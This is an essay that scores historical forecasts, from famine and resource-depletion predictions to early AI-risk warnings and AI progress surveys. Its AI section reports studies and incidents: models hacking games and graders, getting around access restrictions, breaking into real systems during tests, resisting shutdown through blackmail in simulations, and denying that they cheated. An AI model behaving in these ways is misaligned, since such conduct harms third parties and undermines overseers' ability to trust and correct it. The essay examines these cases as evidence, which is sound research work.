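Their reasoning went back to Thomas Malthus, an English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow the food supply until famine cuts it back. Severe droughts in India in 1965 and 1966 made the idea look urgent again.

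### The argument of the Paddocks and Ehrlich

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired American diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*, written the following year, sets out most of their premises:

1. In poor countries, death rates were falling while birth rates stayed high, so populations would keep growing fast. Nearly half the people there were already under 15.
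2. Farm output in those countries was almost static.
3. Better farming or fewer births could close the gap in principle, but neither could do so in time.
4. From 1975 the United States would no longer have enough spare grain to fill the gap, and Canada, Australia and Argentina would not export significant amounts.

The Paddocks concluded that mass famine would begin around 1975 and that the United States should ration its food aid the way army doctors sort the wounded. They put India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries that "can't be saved".

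Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, praised this proposal in *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968. He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. Later printings changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s". The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

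### Famine deaths and food supply since the 1960s

Famines probably killed about 4 million people in the 1970s. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) lists 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh in 1974, 1.21 million in Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, 230,000 in the Chinese province of Henan in 1975, and 103,000 in East Timor. An earlier version, *Historic Famines* (2024), adds 101,000 in the Sahel from 1969 to 1974. Famine caused by the war in Biafra, Nigeria, killed 1.3 million people from 1968 to 1970. If each famine's deaths are spread evenly over its years, as in Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025), these famines account for about 3.6 million deaths in the 1970s. An Ethiopian famine probably accounts for the rest.

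"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so the magnitude ratio is at least 50. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths at fewer than 9 million even for the whole period from 1970 to 2022. The predicted famine has not occurred, so the timing error is at least −51 years and still growing.

| Decade | Famine deaths | Population growth over the decade | Food supply per person per day |
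| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | more than 15 million | 23% | 2,358 kcal (1964–66) |
| 1970s | about 4 million | 20% | 2,435 kcal (1974–76) |
| 1980s | 1–2 million | 20% | 2,655 kcal (1984–86) |
| 1990s | 1.4 million | 16% | 2,803 kcal (1997–99) |

The death figures for the 1960s and 1990s come from the famine researcher Alex de Waal, as published in an Associated Press report in The Durango Herald. The figure for the 1980s is the range per decade that Human Progress' *Famines Kill Far Fewer People Today Than They Did in the Past* gives for recent decades. The population figures come from the United Nations and the food figures from its Food and Agriculture Organization.

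The steep fall in famine deaths after the 1960s is weak evidence against Ehrlich, because most of that decade's deaths came from China's Great Leap Forward, which ended before either book appeared. The food figures are stronger evidence. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, the world's population grew by 22 percent and food per person by 3 percent, so total food supply grew by about 26 percent. The overall death rate also fell, contrary to Ehrlich's forecast, from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

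According to the same article, Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That count includes chronic undernourishment, which kills mostly small children by making them more vulnerable to infections. The choice of what to count matters as much here as for antibiotic resistance. On Ehrlich's count, hunger killed 50 to 70 million people per decade, and the magnitude ratio falls to between 3 and 4. But chronic hunger was already killing people on this scale before 1968, whereas Ehrlich had forecast a new catastrophe that would raise the death rate.

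The famines of the 1970s also had causes other than the one in the books. Nigeria's government blockaded Biafra, and the Khmer Rouge starved Cambodians through forced collectivization. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) explains that food per person in Bangladesh had not fallen significantly. Floods led traders and households to expect a shortage, so they bought and hoarded rice until the poor could not afford it. The United States had also cut off food aid in a dispute over Bangladesh's trade with Cuba.

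Our World in Data also compares hunger across countries over 25 years. Hunger was worse in countries with fast-growing populations, but it also fell most in those countries. They had the most room to improve, which explains part of the fall, and the data omit Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Still, if population growth by itself caused famine, hunger should have risen where populations grew fast.

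### What the argument left out

The second and third premises failed first. In the 1940s and 1950s the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug and colleagues in Mexico had bred short-stemmed wheat. Traditional wheat grows tall when a farmer adds nitrogen fertiliser and falls over under the weight of its grain. The short plants stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. They also tolerate different day lengths, so varieties from Mexico could grow in India. Breeders in the Philippines released a similar rice in 1966.

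Ehrlich wrote that he did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and the harvest of 1968, the year his book came out, beat the previous record by about a third. The population had grown by about 165 million by 1980, and the World Peace Foundation lists no Indian famine in the 1970s that killed 100,000 people or more.

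These crops yield well only with plenty of water and fertiliser, so the gains could be lost if either runs short. The World Hunger Education Service's *India's Conquest of Famine* warns that a blockade of fertiliser from the Middle East may now threaten Indian harvests.

The fourth premise, about exports, was also wrong, because American grain exports more than doubled during the 1970s. When food can be traded and transported, a failed harvest may cause a local shortage instead of a famine. Similar weather struck northern China in the 1870s and again in the 1920s. The famine in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, and the one in the 1920s killed half a million. Our World in Data attributes the difference partly to better transport.

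Birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman worldwide in the 1960s to fewer than 2.5 today, but too late to explain why the famine forecasts for the 1970s were wrong. About 120 million babies were born each year around 1970, so cutting births by a tenth for the whole decade would have reduced the world's population in 1980 by less than 3 percent.

Unlike the early climate forecasters, the famine forecasters predicted the driver of the hazard, population growth, roughly correctly, so nearly all of their error came from their account of how that growth would lead to famine. They treated farming as fixed when it was changing fastest.

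### Whether the warnings deserve credit for the response

The effort that prevented famine was under way before Ehrlich's forecast. This counts against the possible defence that the forecast was self-defeating because fear of famine prompted that effort. The Rockefeller Foundation began the Mexican wheat programme in 1943, and India bought 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, a year before the Paddocks' book. President Lyndon Johnson was also already withholding wheat from India in 1966 to make its government do more about birth control. Ehrlich had written that nothing could prevent the rise in deaths, which is hard to reconcile with crediting his forecast for preventing it.

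Earlier warnings have a better claim to have prompted the response, since fear that hunger would lead to unrest and communism was one reason American foundations and governments paid for crop research. The warnings of mass famine were therefore not quite a false alarm, because people did act deliberately against hunger. The forecasters' mistake was to leave out work that other scientists had already started and, in some countries, nearly finished.

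The books had more influence on population policy, and some of it did harm. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* argues that Ehrlich helped create the fear behind sterilization programmes there. He did not start India's family planning policy, which the government had promoted since the early 1950s. But during the state of emergency that began in 1975, the government sterilized about 8 million people in a single year, many of them under pressure. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, points out that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for compulsory sterilization. The Paddocks' advice could have done even more harm, because it would have cut off food aid to India, whose wheat harvest nearly doubled between 1965 and 1971.

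Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing fast, so "wrong about everything" goes too far. He conceded little. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) described the original book's basic message as even more important than it had been forty years earlier.

### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, made a more careful argument about the same fear. All four worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and academics, commissioned the study. Their computer model, World3, simulates the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100. Its five main variables are population, industrial output, food production, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution.

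Two reinforcing feedbacks drive growth in the model: more people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Other feedbacks limit growth. Factories wear out, pollution and hunger raise the death rate, and mining gets harder as resources run down.

Resource depletion causes the collapse in World3's standard run, which assumes no major change in how people behave. The model starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Obtaining them takes 5 percent of industrial capital while at least 60 percent of the original stock remains, 10 percent when half remains, and 50 percent when 30 percent remains.

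Suppose there are 100 units of capital and people reinvest 30 percent of output. In World3, three units of working capital produce one unit of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years, so about 7.1 units wear out annually.

- If mining takes 5 percent of capital, output is 95 ÷ 3 = 31.7, and investment is 9.5. Capital grows.
- If mining takes 50 percent, output is 50 ÷ 3 = 16.7, and investment is 5.0. Capital shrinks.

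Farming in the model depends on industry for fertiliser and machines, so food production falls as well. Delays make the fall steeper, because pollution takes about 20 years to do its damage and a young population keeps growing for decades after families get smaller. The simulated world therefore overshoots what it can sustain before the full effects appear.

In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to drop sharply around 2015, the death rate climbs from about 2020, and population falls after about 2030. The physicist Graham Turner later read these dates from the curves. *The Limits to Growth* put more weight on the general shape than on exact years, and concluded that growth would probably end within a hundred years if nothing changed.

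### The prediction the book did not make

Critics have often claimed that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of oil or various metals by 2000. The claim comes from a table that shows how long known reserves would last under different assumptions. If reserves would last s years at constant use, and use instead grows at a rate r, they last

years = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r.

A table in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) lists known oil reserves in 1970 as enough for 31 years at constant use. With use growing by 3.9 percent a year, they would last ln(0.039 × 31 + 1) ÷ 0.039, or about 20 years. This figure is the source of the claim that the book predicted oil would run out by about 1990. But the table's next column assumes five times the known reserves, which would last 50 years. *The Limits to Growth* expected new discoveries and used the table to show how little time even a fivefold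 increase adds when use grows exponentially. It forecast that most important resources would be extremely costly by 2072, a hundred years after publication. In its standard run, well over half the resources are still in the ground in 2000.

### Comparisons with later data

*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared data from 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios. The standard run fitted the data well for most variables. The other two scenarios, in which technology or deliberate restraint prevents collapse, fitted worse. Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) extended the data to about 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

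Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared data with four scenarios from a later version of World3. Two very different scenarios fitted best, and the data gave little basis for choosing between them. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse because of pollution. In the other, rapid technological progress leads to only a moderate decline.

In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data more closely. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Because they fitted the model to those data, the closer match is not evidence that it forecasts well.

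Even the fits without adjustment are weak evidence, because growth continues for decades in all the scenarios and any smooth upward curve would match. The world's population was 3.7 billion in 1970 and growing by about 2 percent a year. Extending that growth for thirty years, without any limits or theory, gives 6.7 billion for 2000, only 9 percent above the real number. World3 differs from simple extrapolation because it predicts that growth will turn into collapse, and nobody can test that prediction before the turning point.

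In the original standard run, manufacturing output per person should have been dropping sharply between 2015 and 2023. According to the United Nations, it grew by about a sixth. On Turner's reading, the forecast decline was therefore at least eight years too early by 2023. This counts against the standard run but not against the versions that assume more resources, because their peaks come later.

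### The economists' criticism and the reply

Economists attacked the model at once. William Nordhaus's *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973) criticized World3's predecessor for relationships with no empirical basis and for leaving out prices and technical progress. When copper gets scarce, for example, its price rises, so mining companies look for more, manufacturers use less, and engineers switch to aluminium or glass fibre. In *Models of Doom* (1973), researchers at the University of Sussex showed that steady annual improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

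The authors replied that World3 does include such responses, with realistic costs and delays. They had also run it with plentiful resources, much cleaner industry, higher farm yields and perfect birth control. Growth still ended before 2100, because removing one limit let the simulated economy expand until it hit another.

Those runs mostly gave the model a single large improvement in technology, whereas the critics assumed that technology would keep improving. The two sides therefore disagree about whether technology can keep pace with growth for as long as growth lasts, and a model cannot settle that by assuming an answer. The critics have been right so far about food, as world cereal yields per hectare have roughly tripled since 1961. *The Limits to Growth* has the better record on pollution. It projected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide for 2000, and the actual figure was about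 370. Farmers and mining companies profit from relieving a shortage, but for most of that period nobody had to pay for emitting carbon dioxide, so rising concentrations triggered no comparable response.

### The bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjustment for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

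This forecast was unusually easy to score because the two sides had agreed in advance on the quantities, the date and the rule for deciding the winner. World population grew by about 870 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket ended up worth $423.93, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's timing was also good, because metal prices were high in 1980 after the 1970s commodity boom. Average US copper prices, adjusted for consumer price inflation, show how much the starting year matters.

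| Decade | Change in real copper price | Winner on copper alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1990 | −23% | Simon |
| 1990–2000 | −46% | Simon |
| 2000–2010 | +212% | Ehrlich |
| 2010–2020 | −31% | Simon |

*Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet on all five metals for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. *Luck or Insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) measured prices by how long people had to work to afford the metals and found that Simon would have won most of the time. Wages have grown faster than consumer prices, so a metal can rise in price relative to other goods while becoming easier for workers to afford.

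## Early warnings about how AI would go wrong, compared with observed behaviour

The best-known early warnings about artificial intelligence, published between 1951 and 2016, contain almost no quantities or dates, unlike Simon and Ehrlich's bet. We can therefore grade only the mechanisms they described, as with Fleming's lecture on penicillin. These warnings were also harder to make than most of the others. Arrhenius could look up measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, while the first people to warn about AI were describing machines that nobody had built.

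### The warnings from Turing to Amodei

The fear of AI began in fiction, which *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. The mathematician Alan Turing was one of the first scientists to take it seriously. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that thinking machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not explain how this would happen, but his argument did not depend on knowing how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing the winning moves.

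In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, described a more specific danger. If a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt it, they must be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, a machine that learns to plan a war by playing war games that award points for victory might win on points with a plan that destroys the country it is meant to defend.

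In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could do every kind of intellectual work better than any person. Because that work includes designing machines, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

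The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some sub-goals are useful for almost any aim. A robot built only to play chess will win fewer games if someone switches it off, and more if it has extra computing power. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, it would therefore resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a machine that makes paperclips and has reason to turn everything within reach, including people, into more paperclips. He also wrote that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, so that nobody would correct it.

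*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and five colleagues, dealt with smaller accidents. If engineers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by covering its camera. This is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. Amodei and his colleagues also warned about side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.

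### Gaming the task

Reward hacking is the easiest of these mechanisms to test, because a researcher can leave a loophole in a task and count how often models use it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it could not beat. o3 won no games fairly, but hacked the game's software in 88 percent of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the pieces' positions.

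More recent tests use ordinary office and programming tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on a computer. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest figure was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which is similar to the 2016 example of the vase.

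Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, each of which required finding a hidden piece of data. With the standard instructions, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often after a warning than without one.

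The mechanism that Wiener and Amodei described is therefore well confirmed. Wiener deserves more credit for foresight, because by 2016 researchers had already seen small examples of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions an automatically designed circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

### Working around restrictions

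Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that machines would get around limits whenever this helped them reach a goal. In nine of ten runs of a test by the security firm Aikido, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got around a simulated gym's limit on when members could book, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

Claude has done similar things on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case:

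- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than earlier incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of these break-ins, all during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

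These four cases are ambiguous evidence for Omohundro's warning, since a model that attacks a computer in a hacking exercise may only be following instructions. A fifth incident is harder to explain that way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

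Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault fits Omohundro's prediction that a machine with a harmless goal may break into other computers to reach it. But Omohundro and Bostrom also expected machines to gather power and resources because these help with almost any goal, and the incidents do not show this. The Jerusalem Post reports that in simulated settings, models from several developers have also resisted shutdown or replacement, sometimes by blackmail.

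### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument requires that machines speed up the design of better machines, and that each improvement outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series is over within 24 months. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion.

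The evidence for the first condition is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though progress has been exceptionally fast.

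A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supported Good more strongly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had extensive access to the company's internal evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes multiply, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times.

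The two results are compatible, because a model can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. In a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Models do much worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's sceptical *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction, objecting that most tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

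Good's second condition is still uncertain. Mowshowitz writes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Good was right that machines would help design better machines, but he expected this to begin with a machine that surpassed people at everything. It has instead begun with models that still need people to choose the research.

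### What the warnings missed or got wrong

Wiener and Bostrom thought it would be very hard to describe human wishes precisely enough for a machine. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so they usually understand an instruction, including much that the user leaves unsaid, such as what counts as a mess.

This has not solved the problem, because models sometimes understand a rule and break it anyway. The Decoder reports that in AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. In Epoch's experiment, Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation, and described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Bostrom partly anticipated this when he wrote that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had given it.

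Bostrom's imagined machine pursues one fixed goal consistently, whereas real models are erratic. The same model may cheat in one run and work honestly in the next, and small changes in its surroundings can have large effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated without having seen another agent do it. Of those who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 percent cheated, compared with 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Turing expected machines to learn from each other, but neither he nor the later writers warned that cheating would spread this way.

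Early forecasters also did not foresee that stories about dangerous AI might make AI more dangerous. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced Claude's blackmail in simulated tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is correct, warnings about AI may have been slightly self-fulfilling, by contributing to the behaviour they described.

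Some critics had argued that safety research was premature. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a 2015 interview in which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared it to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The criticism was reasonable for attempts to design safeguards for unknown machines, since the machines turned out to be so different from those expected. It applies less well to the warnings, because the mechanism Wiener described also occurs in machines he could not have imagined.

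### From a real mechanism to large harm

The claims that a mechanism exists, that it causes large-scale harm, and that it leads to catastrophe need separate evidence, because proving one does not prove the next. The evidence for the three varies greatly in strength.

| Predicted mechanism | Does it occur? | Harm at scale | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming a task (Wiener, Amodei) | Yes, in nearly all models tested | Not shown | No evidence |
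| Breaking limits to reach a goal (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Yes, for assigned tasks | Not shown, despite a few real break-ins | No evidence |
| Machines improving machines (Good) | Partly: faster research, no explosion so far | Not shown | No evidence |
| Machines taking control (Turing) | No | – | – |

Sceptics dispute even the first column because the tests are artificial. Palisade's chess task offered no honest way to win, and Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to tempt models. The choice of test also greatly affects the numbers. Anthropic first found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Neither rate applies to everyday use. But the sceptics' objection does not account for the cases on real websites, some of which happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their work.

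The sceptics' point about the size of the harm is stronger. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 of users' online complaints about AI agents. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor damage, and only 121 (3.4 percent) describe severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model assigned the severity ratings. Users are also more likely to post about a deleted database than a trivial mistake, and they cannot report cheating they never noticed.

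According to The Decoder, AISI argues that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models could do more damage and hide it better. This forecast is plausible, especially for hacking, but it does not show that the harm is already large.

Better training may also fix much of the behaviour. Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmail from newer models, and the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. However, a low measured rate can also mean that the tests miss some of the behaviour, which is why UK AISI calls its figures lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the UK AISI study cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic's first search for break-ins also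 missed one of the four, though a later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote and reject a 2019 argument that AI will fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, so people will have time to learn. Small failures have come first so far, and people have learned something from them, since AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. But people can learn only from failures they can see, so this would not protect them from the kind of machine Bostrom feared, which behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

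A catastrophe of the kind Turing or Bostrom described would require an AI system to pursue a harmful aim over a long period, conceal it, and defeat the people trying to stop it. Nobody has observed an AI system doing all three. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the warnings because they concern machines more capable than people, and current models still have worse judgement than people do. Mercer's warning was in a similar position after the Antarctic ice shelves broke up. Their loss supported the mechanism he described but could not show how fast the ice behind them would go.

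Researchers can test AISI's concern before any catastrophe occurs. If it is right, severe incidents should make up a growing share of all incidents as models improve. Reward Hacking in the Wild already tracks the mix of minor and severe reports by month, but a reliable test would need verified incidents and a count of the tasks agents carry out.

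## Forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe, scored where possible

The early warnings about how AI would go wrong gave no dates, but forecasts of what AI will be able to do usually give a date or a number, so we can score many of them. Some have predicted progress too early and others too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They still can't, so his forecast was at least 41 years too early. In the last few years, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress.

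### When researchers expect human-level AI

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median year by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of this was about 2061 in the first survey. It was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The 13-year shift between the last two surveys probably happened because ChatGPT was released between them.

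Two other groups have answered similar questions. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 of its followers for a forecasting contest about 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the contest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

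| Forecasters | Asked about | Year of survey | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2016 | 2061 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Every occupation fully automatable | 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Digest's followers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2025 | 2030 |
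| Panel experts | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work | 2026 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work | 2026 | 2047 |

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, yet researchers in the same survey gave dates for these two milestones that were 69 years apart. The panel's dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, and without the assumption, the experts' answers imply an even chance of such AI by roughly 2057.

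We can't score these dates yet, but some researchers have also forecast narrower achievements. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If so, the timing error is about +28 years for a forecast made less than two years before the event.

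### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some of which would resolve within three years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

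| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, so the forecasts were 10 and 5 years too late. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. However, all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they amount to little more than one test.

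The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not cautious about every technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The machines captured only 0.01 million, which gives magnitude ratios of 32 and 60.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members did better on average than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

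The organisers also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views on long-range risk to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. One possible reason is that many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so a participant could score well overall while badly misjudging AI progress. Knowing where AI is heading may therefore still help in judging its risks, but neither the superforecasters' general record nor the experts' is a reason to accept that group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

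### Forecasts one or two years ahead

The AI Digest's contest asked for forecasts only one year ahead. Its respondents were mostly young AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The last column of the table shows the predicted rise divided by the actual rise.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Predicted ÷ actual rise |
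| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
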